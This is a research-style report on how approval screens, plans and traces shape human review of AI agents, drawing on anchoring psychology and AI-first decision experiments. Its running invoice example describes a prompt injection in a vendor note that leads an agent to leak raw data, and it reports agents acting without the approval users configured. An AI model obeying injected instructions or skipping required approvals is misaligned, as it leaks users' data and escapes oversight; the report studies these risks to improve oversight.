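# How the presentation of an AI agent's plans and actions affects human review

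## What does a person see when asked to approve an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, browsing the web or sending messages. In most current agents, a large language model chooses each step and ordinary software tools carry it out. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that emails the wrong file does harm before anyone reads about it. Developers therefore build in points where a person, called the reviewer, can check what the agent plans to do, is doing or has done, and reject it. Reviewers get most of their information about the agent's work from a screen, and screens differ a good deal in what they show and in what order.

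Approving an agent's actions is a form of human oversight, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar, as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risk sufficiently. A talk at the seminar distinguished a human "in the loop", who approves the system's outputs, from a human "on the loop", who watches the process and can step in. Another talk described what makes oversight effective: enough power over the system, suitable access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. The design of the screen mainly affects access to the facts. A well-meaning reviewer with a working stop button will still let a harmful action through if the screen omits the fact that makes it harmful or the reviewer doesn't notice it.

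*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. While working, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

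Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when a reviewer can recognise it only by considering the pending action together with earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the action itself, such as a proposed transfer to a prohibited recipient.

### Where a person can step in

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes four forms of oversight work: control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and review afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, reports a similar range. Participants set limits beforehand, followed the work as it ran or checked the result, and how closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure and the consequences of a mistake. Approval of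 a single pending action should be treated as a separate step in this sequence, because the agent stops and waits for an answer.

In the invoice task, the user would control the agent in advance through settings, which might confine it to the accounts folder and let it write only to the auditor's address. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works this way. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs on the user's machine inside a sandbox, which limits what the software can touch, usually to the current workspace; network access is off by default, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Such limits are useful, but they would not catch the faulty report, because the file is in the right folder and goes to the right address.

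The reviewer may next see a plan, which lists the steps the agent proposes before it acts: read the invoices, match them to payments, compute totals, write the report, send it. The AI company Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, has a planning mode in which the agent can read and analyse but does not edit the user's source files. A reviewer would probably approve the invoice plan, and rightly. The agent has not yet read the vendor's note, so the plan contains no fault.

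When an agent needs permission to act, the person sees an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or deny one step. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the invoice task, the reviewer sees a request to send report.csv.

While the agent works, the reviewer may also follow its trace, the record of its steps in text, tool calls, screenshots and summaries. The trace includes the step in which the agent selected raw rows instead of totals. That step looks like the ones around it, and a reviewer can spot the problem only if they know and remember the user's restriction.

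The finished result comes last. For a programmer, this is often a set of proposed code changes, which the project's maintainers can still reject. The auditor's email, however, has already been sent, so a reviewer who opens the attachment and discovers the breach can no longer prevent it.

Products do not always give a person all of these chances. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Four of them (the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode) asked the user for decisions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and no way for the user to approve or deny actions, and it opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without approval even when set to "Needs approval". The researchers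 reproduced that behaviour at least three times in June and July.

Some products openly let a second AI model review actions in the user's place. Claude Code's default settings require approval for every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) notes that this prevents a user from starting a large task and walking away. Another drawback is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests repeat. In auto mode, which became available to all Claude Code users in July 2026, a classifier model judges actions instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable option for Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent answers requests to cross the sandbox boundary. A person who switches on either option can still look at the plan, the trace and the result, but sees few of the pending actions.

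### What the prompt displays

The broadest comparison of approval prompts is *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026). It catalogues 21 agent products from public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports up to April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the 21 products pause for approval while the agent runs. The survey sorts the prompts by how much information they give the reviewer. The table shows the survey's main classes with some of its examples, all of which are tools for programmers except ChatGPT and Manus. The last column illustrates each class with the invoice task.

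| What the reviewer sees | Products with such a display | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | "Allow this action?" |
| The raw command or tool call | Claude Code, for commands | The send command, with file name and address |
| The command and an account of its risk | Gemini CLI, Microsoft Agent Framework | The same, with a note that data will leave the company |
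| A file comparison | Claude Code, for file edits; Devin, for code changes | Every line that the agent adds to report.csv |
| An abstract plan | Devin | Reconcile, total, report, send |
| A summary that opens into detail | Cursor's administrator settings, GitHub Copilot's agent mode | "Send report to auditor", with the particulars one click away |

The file comparison in the table would have exposed the fault by showing the reviewer the raw rows, even without a fuller display such as a trace of every step since the task began. But the reviewer would see that comparison when the agent writes the file, and writing raw rows to a local file breaks no rule. When the agent later reaches the forbidden step, the reviewer sees only a file name.

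Wang and colleagues found that, across the products, what they consider the most informative displays accompany approvals of file edits and whole plans. These displays are file comparisons and abstract plans. The most common kind of approval in production is for a single command, and the typical prompt for it shows the raw command on one line. They add that a technical user can often judge an action from the raw command, but other people typically cannot.

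This is good evidence of how companies design their prompts but weaker evidence of what users experience. Wang and colleagues counted products and mechanisms. They did not record how many prompts of each kind people receive or test whether people make worse decisions with the sparse ones. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the material, then one coded the rest and the other spot-checked it. The survey's conclusion that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe now seems out of date, because Michael and Roesner describe auto mode as leaving the approval of all actions to a language model.

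Prompts also differ in the answers they accept. Some allow only yes or no. Many let the user make a "yes" permanent, so that later actions of the same kind proceed without another prompt, and a few let the reviewer edit the action or send the agent a comment. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews and survey that permission systems should distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If the reviewer simply denies the invoice email, the agent can still try a different action with the same file.

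### Breadth and order

These screens differ in two properties that matter for the rest of this report, breadth and order. Breadth is how much the reviewer can see. A screen might show only the pending action, or it might also show the action's exact arguments, the user's original instructions and the history behind the action. Order is what the reviewer sees first. A screen with the same content might open with the user's restriction or with the command, and it might put an AI model's verdict ("low risk") above or below the evidence.

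Hossain and colleagues point out that the reviewer in the invoice case needs to know what the user allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. A conventional prompt only partly describes the pending action and leaves out the rest. A complete log contains all of this information, but the reviewer has to put it together. Hossain and colleagues designed their interface to solve that problem and tested it on cases of this kind.

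Real products tend to change both how much information reviewers see and the order in which they see it. A prompt that opens with a summary and hides the detail behind a click reduces what reviewers initially see and makes them read the summary first. A risk note adds a fact and puts a judgement before the evidence. If reviewers do better with one product than with another, it is unclear from that comparison alone which property helped. To separate the two effects, experiments have to add facts without changing the order, or reorder the same set of facts.

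### How researchers score a review

Hossain and colleagues measure both the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless proposals that they approve. They use both because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect unsafe approval rate, but the agent would get no work done. A better approval screen lowers the unsafe approval rate without also lowering the legitimate approval rate.

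Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the pair of measures because it depends on the share of requests that are forbidden. If two requests in a hundred are forbidden, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 98 percent of the time.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, turns the two rates into two other quantities. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells bad proposals from good ones. The criterion is how ready the reviewer is to reject. Let H be the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects, and F the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects. H is then one minus the unsafe approval rate, and F is one minus the legitimate approval rate. The formulas are:

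d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The theory assumes that every proposal gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which varies from case to case but is stronger on average for bad proposals. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d' in this model as the distance between the average impressions for good and bad proposals, in standard deviations. At a d' of zero, the reviewer cannot tell good proposals from bad ones. The criterion c marks how strong the impression must be before the reviewer says no. A more negative c means a stronger leaning towards rejection, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains in applying these measures to language models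 that act as overseers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers judge 100 forbidden and 100 harmless requests on each of three screens.

| Screen | Forbidden requests rejected (H) | Harmless requests rejected (F) | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 30% | 90% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 90 | 30 | 10% | 70% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

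Screen B cuts unsafe approvals from 30 percent to 10 percent, but d' does not change. Reviewers using it are no better than those using screen A at telling forbidden requests from harmless ones; they reject more of both. Reporting only the drop in unsafe approvals would hide this. Screen C achieves the same drop because its reviewers are better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A company might still prefer B to A if leaking raw invoices does far more harm than delaying a report, though a red warning banner might make reviewers just as cautious with less work than a new display.

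The formulas also show why breadth can matter so much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task in which people search for cues of risk, and they can use only the cues that are accessible to them. If two requests to send report.csv have identical prompts, but the file holds totals in one case and raw rows in the other, a reviewer who knows only the prompt must reject both equally often. H then equals F, and d' is zero. More care or suspicion will shift c, but d' will stay at zero.

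The formulas for these measures assume that impressions of good and bad proposals follow normal curves of equal width, which may not hold for agent actions. They also fail when a reviewer rejects all or none of the proposals in a category, because z is then infinite, so small studies have to apply a correction.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads people to act on wrong recommendations and to overlook problems that the system did not flag. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI output, whatever the cause. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own design, a confident but incorrect summary of what an action will do could produce the automation bias it is meant to counter.

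Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to stay close to the first value or answer they see. It can happen without automation, as when a reviewer reads a colleague's draft plan before thinking about the task and then stays close to that draft. A reviewer who reaches a correct verdict alone, then gives way on seeing that an AI model disagrees, shows automation bias instead, because the AI's answer came too late to anchor the first judgement. The two are hard to separate when the AI's answer is the first thing on the screen, because a reviewer who follows it may be deferring to the machine or may have failed to move far from a starting point.

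## What is anchoring, and how strong is it?

Psychologists first studied anchoring with numbers, and most of the evidence still concerns numbers. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose number was 10 and 45 among people whose number was 65. The number came from a wheel, so participants had good reason to ignore it. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

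The anchoring index expresses the strength of such an effect as one number. It is the difference between the median estimates of two groups, divided by the difference between their anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The wheel-of-fortune figures give an index of a little over a third.

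The index depends partly on which anchors a researcher picks, since very extreme ones enlarge the denominator. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) therefore asked a separate group for estimates without any anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers. This made results from different questions comparable.

A second experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* is more relevant to screen design, because only the order of the material changed. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman think the students multiplied the first few numbers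 and extrapolated too little from the result. The students thus produced their own anchor, and its size depended on which numbers they read first.

In the same article, Tversky and Kahneman argue that anchoring makes people too optimistic about plans in which every step has to work. They cite an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, rather than once from a bag that was half red. The first bet has only about a 48 percent chance of winning (0.9⁷), compared with 50 percent for the second. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this preference to people starting from the chance of a single success and adjusting downwards too little. If an agent proposes ten independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, the plan has only about a 60 percent chance of succeeding. A reviewer who finds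 each step reassuring could easily put the figure much higher.

### Two explanations and their remedies

Tversky and Kahneman believed that people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich later developed this idea, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) lays out its steps. A person checks whether the anchor is plausible and, if it is not, moves away from it and checks again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Because plausible values usually form a range, the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka might start at 0°C, know that this is too warm, and settle on the first lower temperature that seems plausible.

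Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, asked people to describe how they reached their estimates. Participants mentioned adjusting only from starting values they had come up with themselves, like the 0°C in the vodka question. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich again found that these self-generated anchors led people to adjust, while uncertain values from an outside source did not, and that the adjustments tended to be too small.

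That left the anchoring effect of the wheel of fortune unexplained. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. When people compare something with an anchor, they consider whether the two might be equal and recall facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) gives the example of a person who has to say whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. The person thinks of expensive cars, such as Mercedes and BMW, and later bases an estimate on them.

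Strack and Mussweiler tested this on 32 students with questions about the Brandenburg Gate and Cologne Cathedral. Some students first judged whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, others whether it was taller or shorter than 25 metres. They then estimated either its height or its width. The high and low anchors produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions concerned the same dimension, but only 0.24 apart when the dimension changed. If the number alone had caused the effect, it should have influenced estimates of width about as much as estimates of height. The result suggests that people carried over what they had thought about the gate's height, which was of little use for judging its width.

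What a designer should do depends on which explanation is correct. If people stop adjusting too early, then more time, more effort or a reward for accuracy should help them adjust further. If the anchor has brought to mind facts that support it, extra effort may only bring up the same facts, and a remedy has to supply facts against the anchor. Early evidence favoured the second explanation. Experiments from 1996 by Wilson and colleagues, summarised by Mussweiler and colleagues, found that neither a prize for the best estimate nor an explicit warning reduced anchoring, even when the warning gave the direction of the bias.

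Later tests have cast doubt on both explanations. Röseler and colleagues ran four studies with 898 participants in total. The studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They predicted that people with less time would stay closer to the anchor, but found no such effect. In the first study, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was twice or half the true length. High anchors produced estimates about 1,570 kilometres longer on average than low ones. People with a two-minute limit worked about twice as fast as the others but did not anchor significantly more. However, they did not report hurrying more than the others, which is a weakness of the test.

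Röseler and colleagues add that experiments published in 2019 and 2021 have also falsified selective accessibility. Epley and Gilovich's 2006 work on adjustment has replicated poorly too. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one failure and one mixed result. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson argued in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010) that the two theories complement each other. In their view, people do adjust from numbers that others supply, but uncertainty about which direction to adjust makes the adjustment hard to detect.

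Some findings are useful to designers whichever theory of anchoring is right. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered test of many conditions with 1,968 participants. Anchoring grew when people had another mental task to handle or when the anchor was more extreme. It shrank when the anchor was less informative, when people received a debiasing intervention, and when they felt they knew more about the subject. Incentives made little or no difference, and neither did a page break between the anchor and the question, which suggests that moving a number to an earlier screen would not remove its influence. The overall pattern fitted adjustment better than selective accessibility. The finding about mental load is less secure than the rest because one replication in the FORRT entry found that load did not change anchoring.

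### Experts and replication

Expertise offers limited protection against anchoring. In a 1987 study by Northcraft and Neale, experienced estate agents inspected a house and received the information they normally use, including the prices of neighbouring properties. The researchers varied the listing price they gave the agents. According to Strack and Mussweiler, the real listing price was $74,900, and the prices given were $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 and $83,900. The agents' appraisals differed by more than $7,000 between conditions, which Mussweiler and colleagues put at almost 10 percent of the house's value. If that is the difference between the appraisals of the groups given the highest and lowest prices, the anchoring index is about 0.4, close to the figure for the wheel of fortune.

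However, unlike the wheel in the United Nations question, a listing price usually provides some information about a house, so some of the agents' movement would have been sensible if the prices had been genuine. Similarly, *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, describes how prosecutors' demands influence the sentences given by experienced trial judges, but a judge may reasonably treat a prosecutor's view as one piece of evidence about a case.

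Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times. The first Many Labs project, in which laboratories in several countries repeated the same set of published experiments, confirmed classic anchoring in 2014. The largest synthesis, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results titled *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The effect stays large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by that much, and estimates followed normal curves, a random member of the high-anchor group would give a higher estimate than a random member of the low-anchor group about 72 percent of the time.

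The results behind this average differ widely, and almost 94 percent of the variation reflects differences between the studies rather than chance. In legal decisions, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, with signs of possible publication bias. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of the prices that people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments had suggested. In an attempted replication quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak anchoring when people valued ordinary goods and none when they valued lotteries.

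The strength of anchoring seems to depend heavily on how the number relates to the question. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weaker or no effects for random numbers, for numbers on a different dimension, and for incidental anchors, which are numbers that are in view but that the person isn't asked to consider. A 2008 paper by Critcher and Gilovich had claimed an effect for incidental anchors. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reports that when a later Many Labs round repeated one of the paper's experiments on a much larger sample, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations. An unrelated ticket number on an approval screen is therefore unlikely to sway a reviewer, but an estimated cost that the reviewer has to accept or correct probably will.

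Companies probably cannot solve the problem by choosing reviewers who resist anchors, because a person who resists one anchor may well follow the next. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that existing methods do not reliably measure an individual's susceptibility.

### Can a plan anchor as a number does?

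A reviewer of an agent's plan usually has no quantity to estimate, so the closest psychological research is on fixation, in which a first solution keeps people from finding a better one. In a 1991 study, Jansson and Smith gave some designers an example before they began. Those designers tended to carry features of the example, including its faults, into their own work. The example resembles what this report calls a first proposal, the plan or answer that a reviewer sees before any alternative.

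Experiments with chess players show in more detail how fixation works. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) studied the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea blocks a better one. They asked expert players for the shortest solution to a position that had two. One was a well-known sequence that gave checkmate in five moves, which all the players quickly noticed. The other was less familiar but took only three moves (Bilalić, 2010). After finding the first solution, the players said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had.

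This result matters for oversight because the players' reports were sincere but wrong. A reviewer who says "I checked for other problems" may likewise have spent the time rereading the parts of the screen that fit the plan. The habit can also be useful because it produces quick responses in familiar situations, as Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) point out in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*.

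Fixation on a familiar solution can impair even skilled people. In Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *Inflexibility of Experts*, it cut chess experts' performance to the level normally expected of players three standard deviations weaker, though the strongest experts were less affected. Fixation was also limited when the familiar move was a blunder. In Sheridan and Reingold's *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013), all of the experts and most of the novices avoided such a move, and their attention gradually moved away from it.

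These findings suggest that a first proposal is most likely to mislead when it is reasonable but flawed. A reviewer will probably notice if a plan deletes the accounts folder. The plan in the invoice task looks competent, so the reviewer may not notice that it lacks a step, such as checking the file's contents before the agent sends it. Once the reviewer has accepted the plan, a request to send report.csv also looks like its natural last step. The chess experiments did not test this kind of review, and an important difference is that the players thought of the first solution themselves rather than reading it on a screen.

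Anchoring on a plan differs from numerical anchoring in other ways too. A person can move an estimate from 65 to 45, but plans don't lie on a numerical scale. Two plans that differ in a single step may have very different consequences, and two plans with quite different wording may do the same thing. Researchers therefore cannot calculate an anchoring index for plans and have to count something else, such as how many features of the first proposal remain in the reviewer's preferred plan, or how often the reviewer misses a fault.

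A reviewer could still adjust from the agent's plan in a looser sense, by editing one suspicious step, finding the result acceptable and stopping, even though a different approach would be safer. But many approval prompts offer only a choice between allowing and denying, and there is less evidence of anchoring in such choices. Röseler and colleagues found that anchoring largely vanished in two of their studies, one in which people answered on a visual scale and one in which they chose between two options. Those tasks involved distances between cities and counts of letters, so they provide little direct evidence about how people decide whether to let an agent send an email.

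Any pull towards a number from a wheel of fortune is an error, because the number contains no information about African countries. But a plan from an agent that usually works well is evidence about how to do the task, so reviewers are often right to give it weight. Showing that reviewers stay close to the agent's plan is therefore not enough to show a bias. A better test would give every reviewer the same two plans and the same facts, change only which plan came first, and measure whether the order affected their choices. When the first proposal is an AI's answer, researchers also have to separate the effect of seeing it first from the effect of trusting the AI.

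### Considering the opposite

The best-known remedy is to make people think of reasons the anchor is wrong. Mussweiler and colleagues tested it on 60 German car experts (44 mechanics and 16 dealers), all with more than five years in the job. An experimenter arrived at each expert's workplace with a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, gave its mileage and year, and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He mentioned to some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and to others that it should sell for about 5,000. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and charge 4,500.

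Every expert first said whether the suggested price was too high or too low. Half then estimated the car's value straight away. The experimenter told the other half that a friend had also called the price too high or too low, and asked them for arguments against that price before they gave their estimates. The table shows the average estimates in marks. The index here uses averages instead of medians, and the effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics.

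| Condition | After the 5,000 anchor | After the 2,800 anchor | Gap | Anchoring index | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| Arguments against the anchor | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Listing arguments reduced the gap by two thirds. But each of the four groups had only 15 experts, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 20 to about 1,370 marks. The experts who listed arguments had also just heard that a friend disagreed with the price, and that opinion alone might have moved their estimates. Later work gives the general approach some support, since both *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* associate debiasing interventions with weaker anchoring.

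A second experiment suggests how the remedy works. Mussweiler and colleagues gave 31 students supposedly random anchors of 20 or 80 percent and asked them to estimate the chances of two events in German politics. Some students first listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it would not, and the rest listed none. Reasons for the event raised the estimates and reasons against it lowered them, whichever anchor the students had seen. The anchors still affected the estimates, and listing reasons did not significantly change the size of that effect. Arguments against an anchor therefore seem to offset its effect without weakening it. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make an accurate judgement worse, as can happen when the anchor is right.

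Always asking reviewers of agent actions "Why might this action be wrong?" might shift only their criterion. It could improve their sensitivity only if they found objections to bad proposals more readily than to good ones. The car experts' answers give some reason to think they might. The experts found an average of 2.67 arguments against the price of 5,000 marks but only 1.33 against 2,800, which was much closer to what they thought the car was worth.

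## Does seeing the AI's answer first weaken a reviewer's own judgement?

In most experiments, seeing the AI's answer first weakens reviewers' own judgement. The effect ranges from barely measurable to large and is harmful mainly when the AI is wrong. The experiments compare AI-first order, where people see the AI's answer before judging the case, with human-first order, where they record their own judgement, then see the AI's answer and can change their minds. The cases are diagnoses, predictions and pieces of code, not requests by an agent to act, so their relevance to agent oversight is an inference.

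A formula from *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain how an AI's answer can both help and hurt the same person. For yes-or-no questions:

accuracy of the person with the AI = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

Here a is the share of cases the AI gets right, R is the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and W is the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts (the over-reliance rate). A screen that draws people towards the AI's answer tends to raise both R and W, so people do better on the cases the AI gets right and worse on those it gets wrong.

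### Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first or second

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI tool gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle next to those that scored 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight entered a diagnosis before clicking a button to see the output. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it.

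| Measure | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

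The "clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least. On these, the AI-first group was more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is consistent with the formula.

Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93 percent. The red triangles allow a sharper test, because an X-ray finding that the AI scores at 58 percent should look much like one it scores at 62 percent, but only the second gets a triangle. In the AI-first group, radiologists identified 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold for a triangle and 48 percent of those just above it. In the human-first group, they identified 25 and 40 percent. The triangle added almost no information to the confidence score, which both groups could also see, but it influenced radiologists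 more when they saw it before making up their minds.

The human-first group revised only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5 percent of the diagnoses that initially conflicted with the AI. Recording a judgement first protected the group from some of the AI's mistakes but also kept it from using much of the AI's good advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people find it burdensome to reopen an analysis they have just finished. The radiologists also had some reason to ignore the tool, because only 52 percent of its flags were correct.

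Order seemed to matter less when the stakes were higher. For findings that needed immediate care, radiologists accepted 67 percent of the AI's flags in the AI-first group and 65 percent in the human-first group. For other findings, they accepted 76 and 65 percent. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the main results, so it offers only limited reassurance about the oversight of dangerous actions. The study was also small, and the overall difference in acceptance rates (71 and 65 percent) was statistically significant only at the lenient threshold the researchers had set.

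### Wrong advice before and after a judgement

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. An official sees the system's assessment first, then clicks one button to confirm it or another to modify it, and never has to state an independent view. This layout is similar to an approval prompt. Officials reportedly disagree with the system only 3.2 percent of the time, but whether this shows over-reliance depends on how often they should have disagreed.

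In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. For each case, they read seven testimonies that all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly for the first two cases and incorrectly for the third. The AI-first group of 76 people confirmed or modified the AI's rating and then gave their own judgement, without the rating on the screen. The human-first group of 74 did these steps in the opposite order.

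Across this experiment and a second, preregistered one, wrong AI support made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. The AI's error should have been easy to spot because it contradicted all the testimonies, but people may have trusted the AI somewhat because it had just been right twice. The design also favours the human-first group in one respect, because a judgement that people make before seeing the AI's answer cannot reflect the AI's error. For oversight, it matters more whether people stick to that judgement when they later have to confirm or modify what the AI proposes.

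Earlier studies give mixed results on whether people perform better when they make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, people were most accurate when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another after. Fogliato and colleagues describe that gain as marginal. They also cite their own 2021 experiment, which found no anchoring and no difference in performance between judging first and seeing the AI's answer first.

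### Does more time help?

Rastogi and colleagues treat anchoring on an AI as giving its answer too much weight. In their model, a person deciding between two options multiplies three odds:

final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An unbiased person uses exponents of 1. Anchoring on the AI means that β is greater than 1.

Suppose a reviewer reads the request to send report.csv and finds evidence that is six times as likely if the action is unsafe as if it is safe. An AI checker that is right 80 percent of the time calls the action safe, which favors safe by four to one. If the reviewer initially thought safe and unsafe equally likely, the odds that the action is unsafe are now 6/4, or 1.5 to 1, and the reviewer should reject it. If β is 1.5, the checker's verdict counts eight to one (4^1.5) instead, so the odds fall to 6/8 and the reviewer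 approves the action.

In the model, this bias looks the same as overconfidence in the AI. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the checker is right 89 percent of the time would also treat its verdict as eight-to-one evidence, even without anchoring. The same problem affects the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, which measure anchoring by agreement with the AI. In the first, they told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but only 58 percent of its predictions in the main part of the test were correct.

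In that experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more with the AI's prediction in view and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that more time reduces anchoring. But nobody worked without the AI, so people may simply have predicted better when they had longer to think.

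A second experiment, with 479 participants, included a group without AI help and gave people some facts about the students that the AI lacked. In cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who worked alone and had 25 seconds were right 61.8 percent of the time. People who had the same amount of time but saw the AI's prediction were right only 37.5 percent of the time, hardly better than the 36.4 percent for a group that had 17.5 seconds for every case. Accuracy in these cases rose to 43.8 percent among people who had 25 seconds and also saw that the AI's confidence was low.

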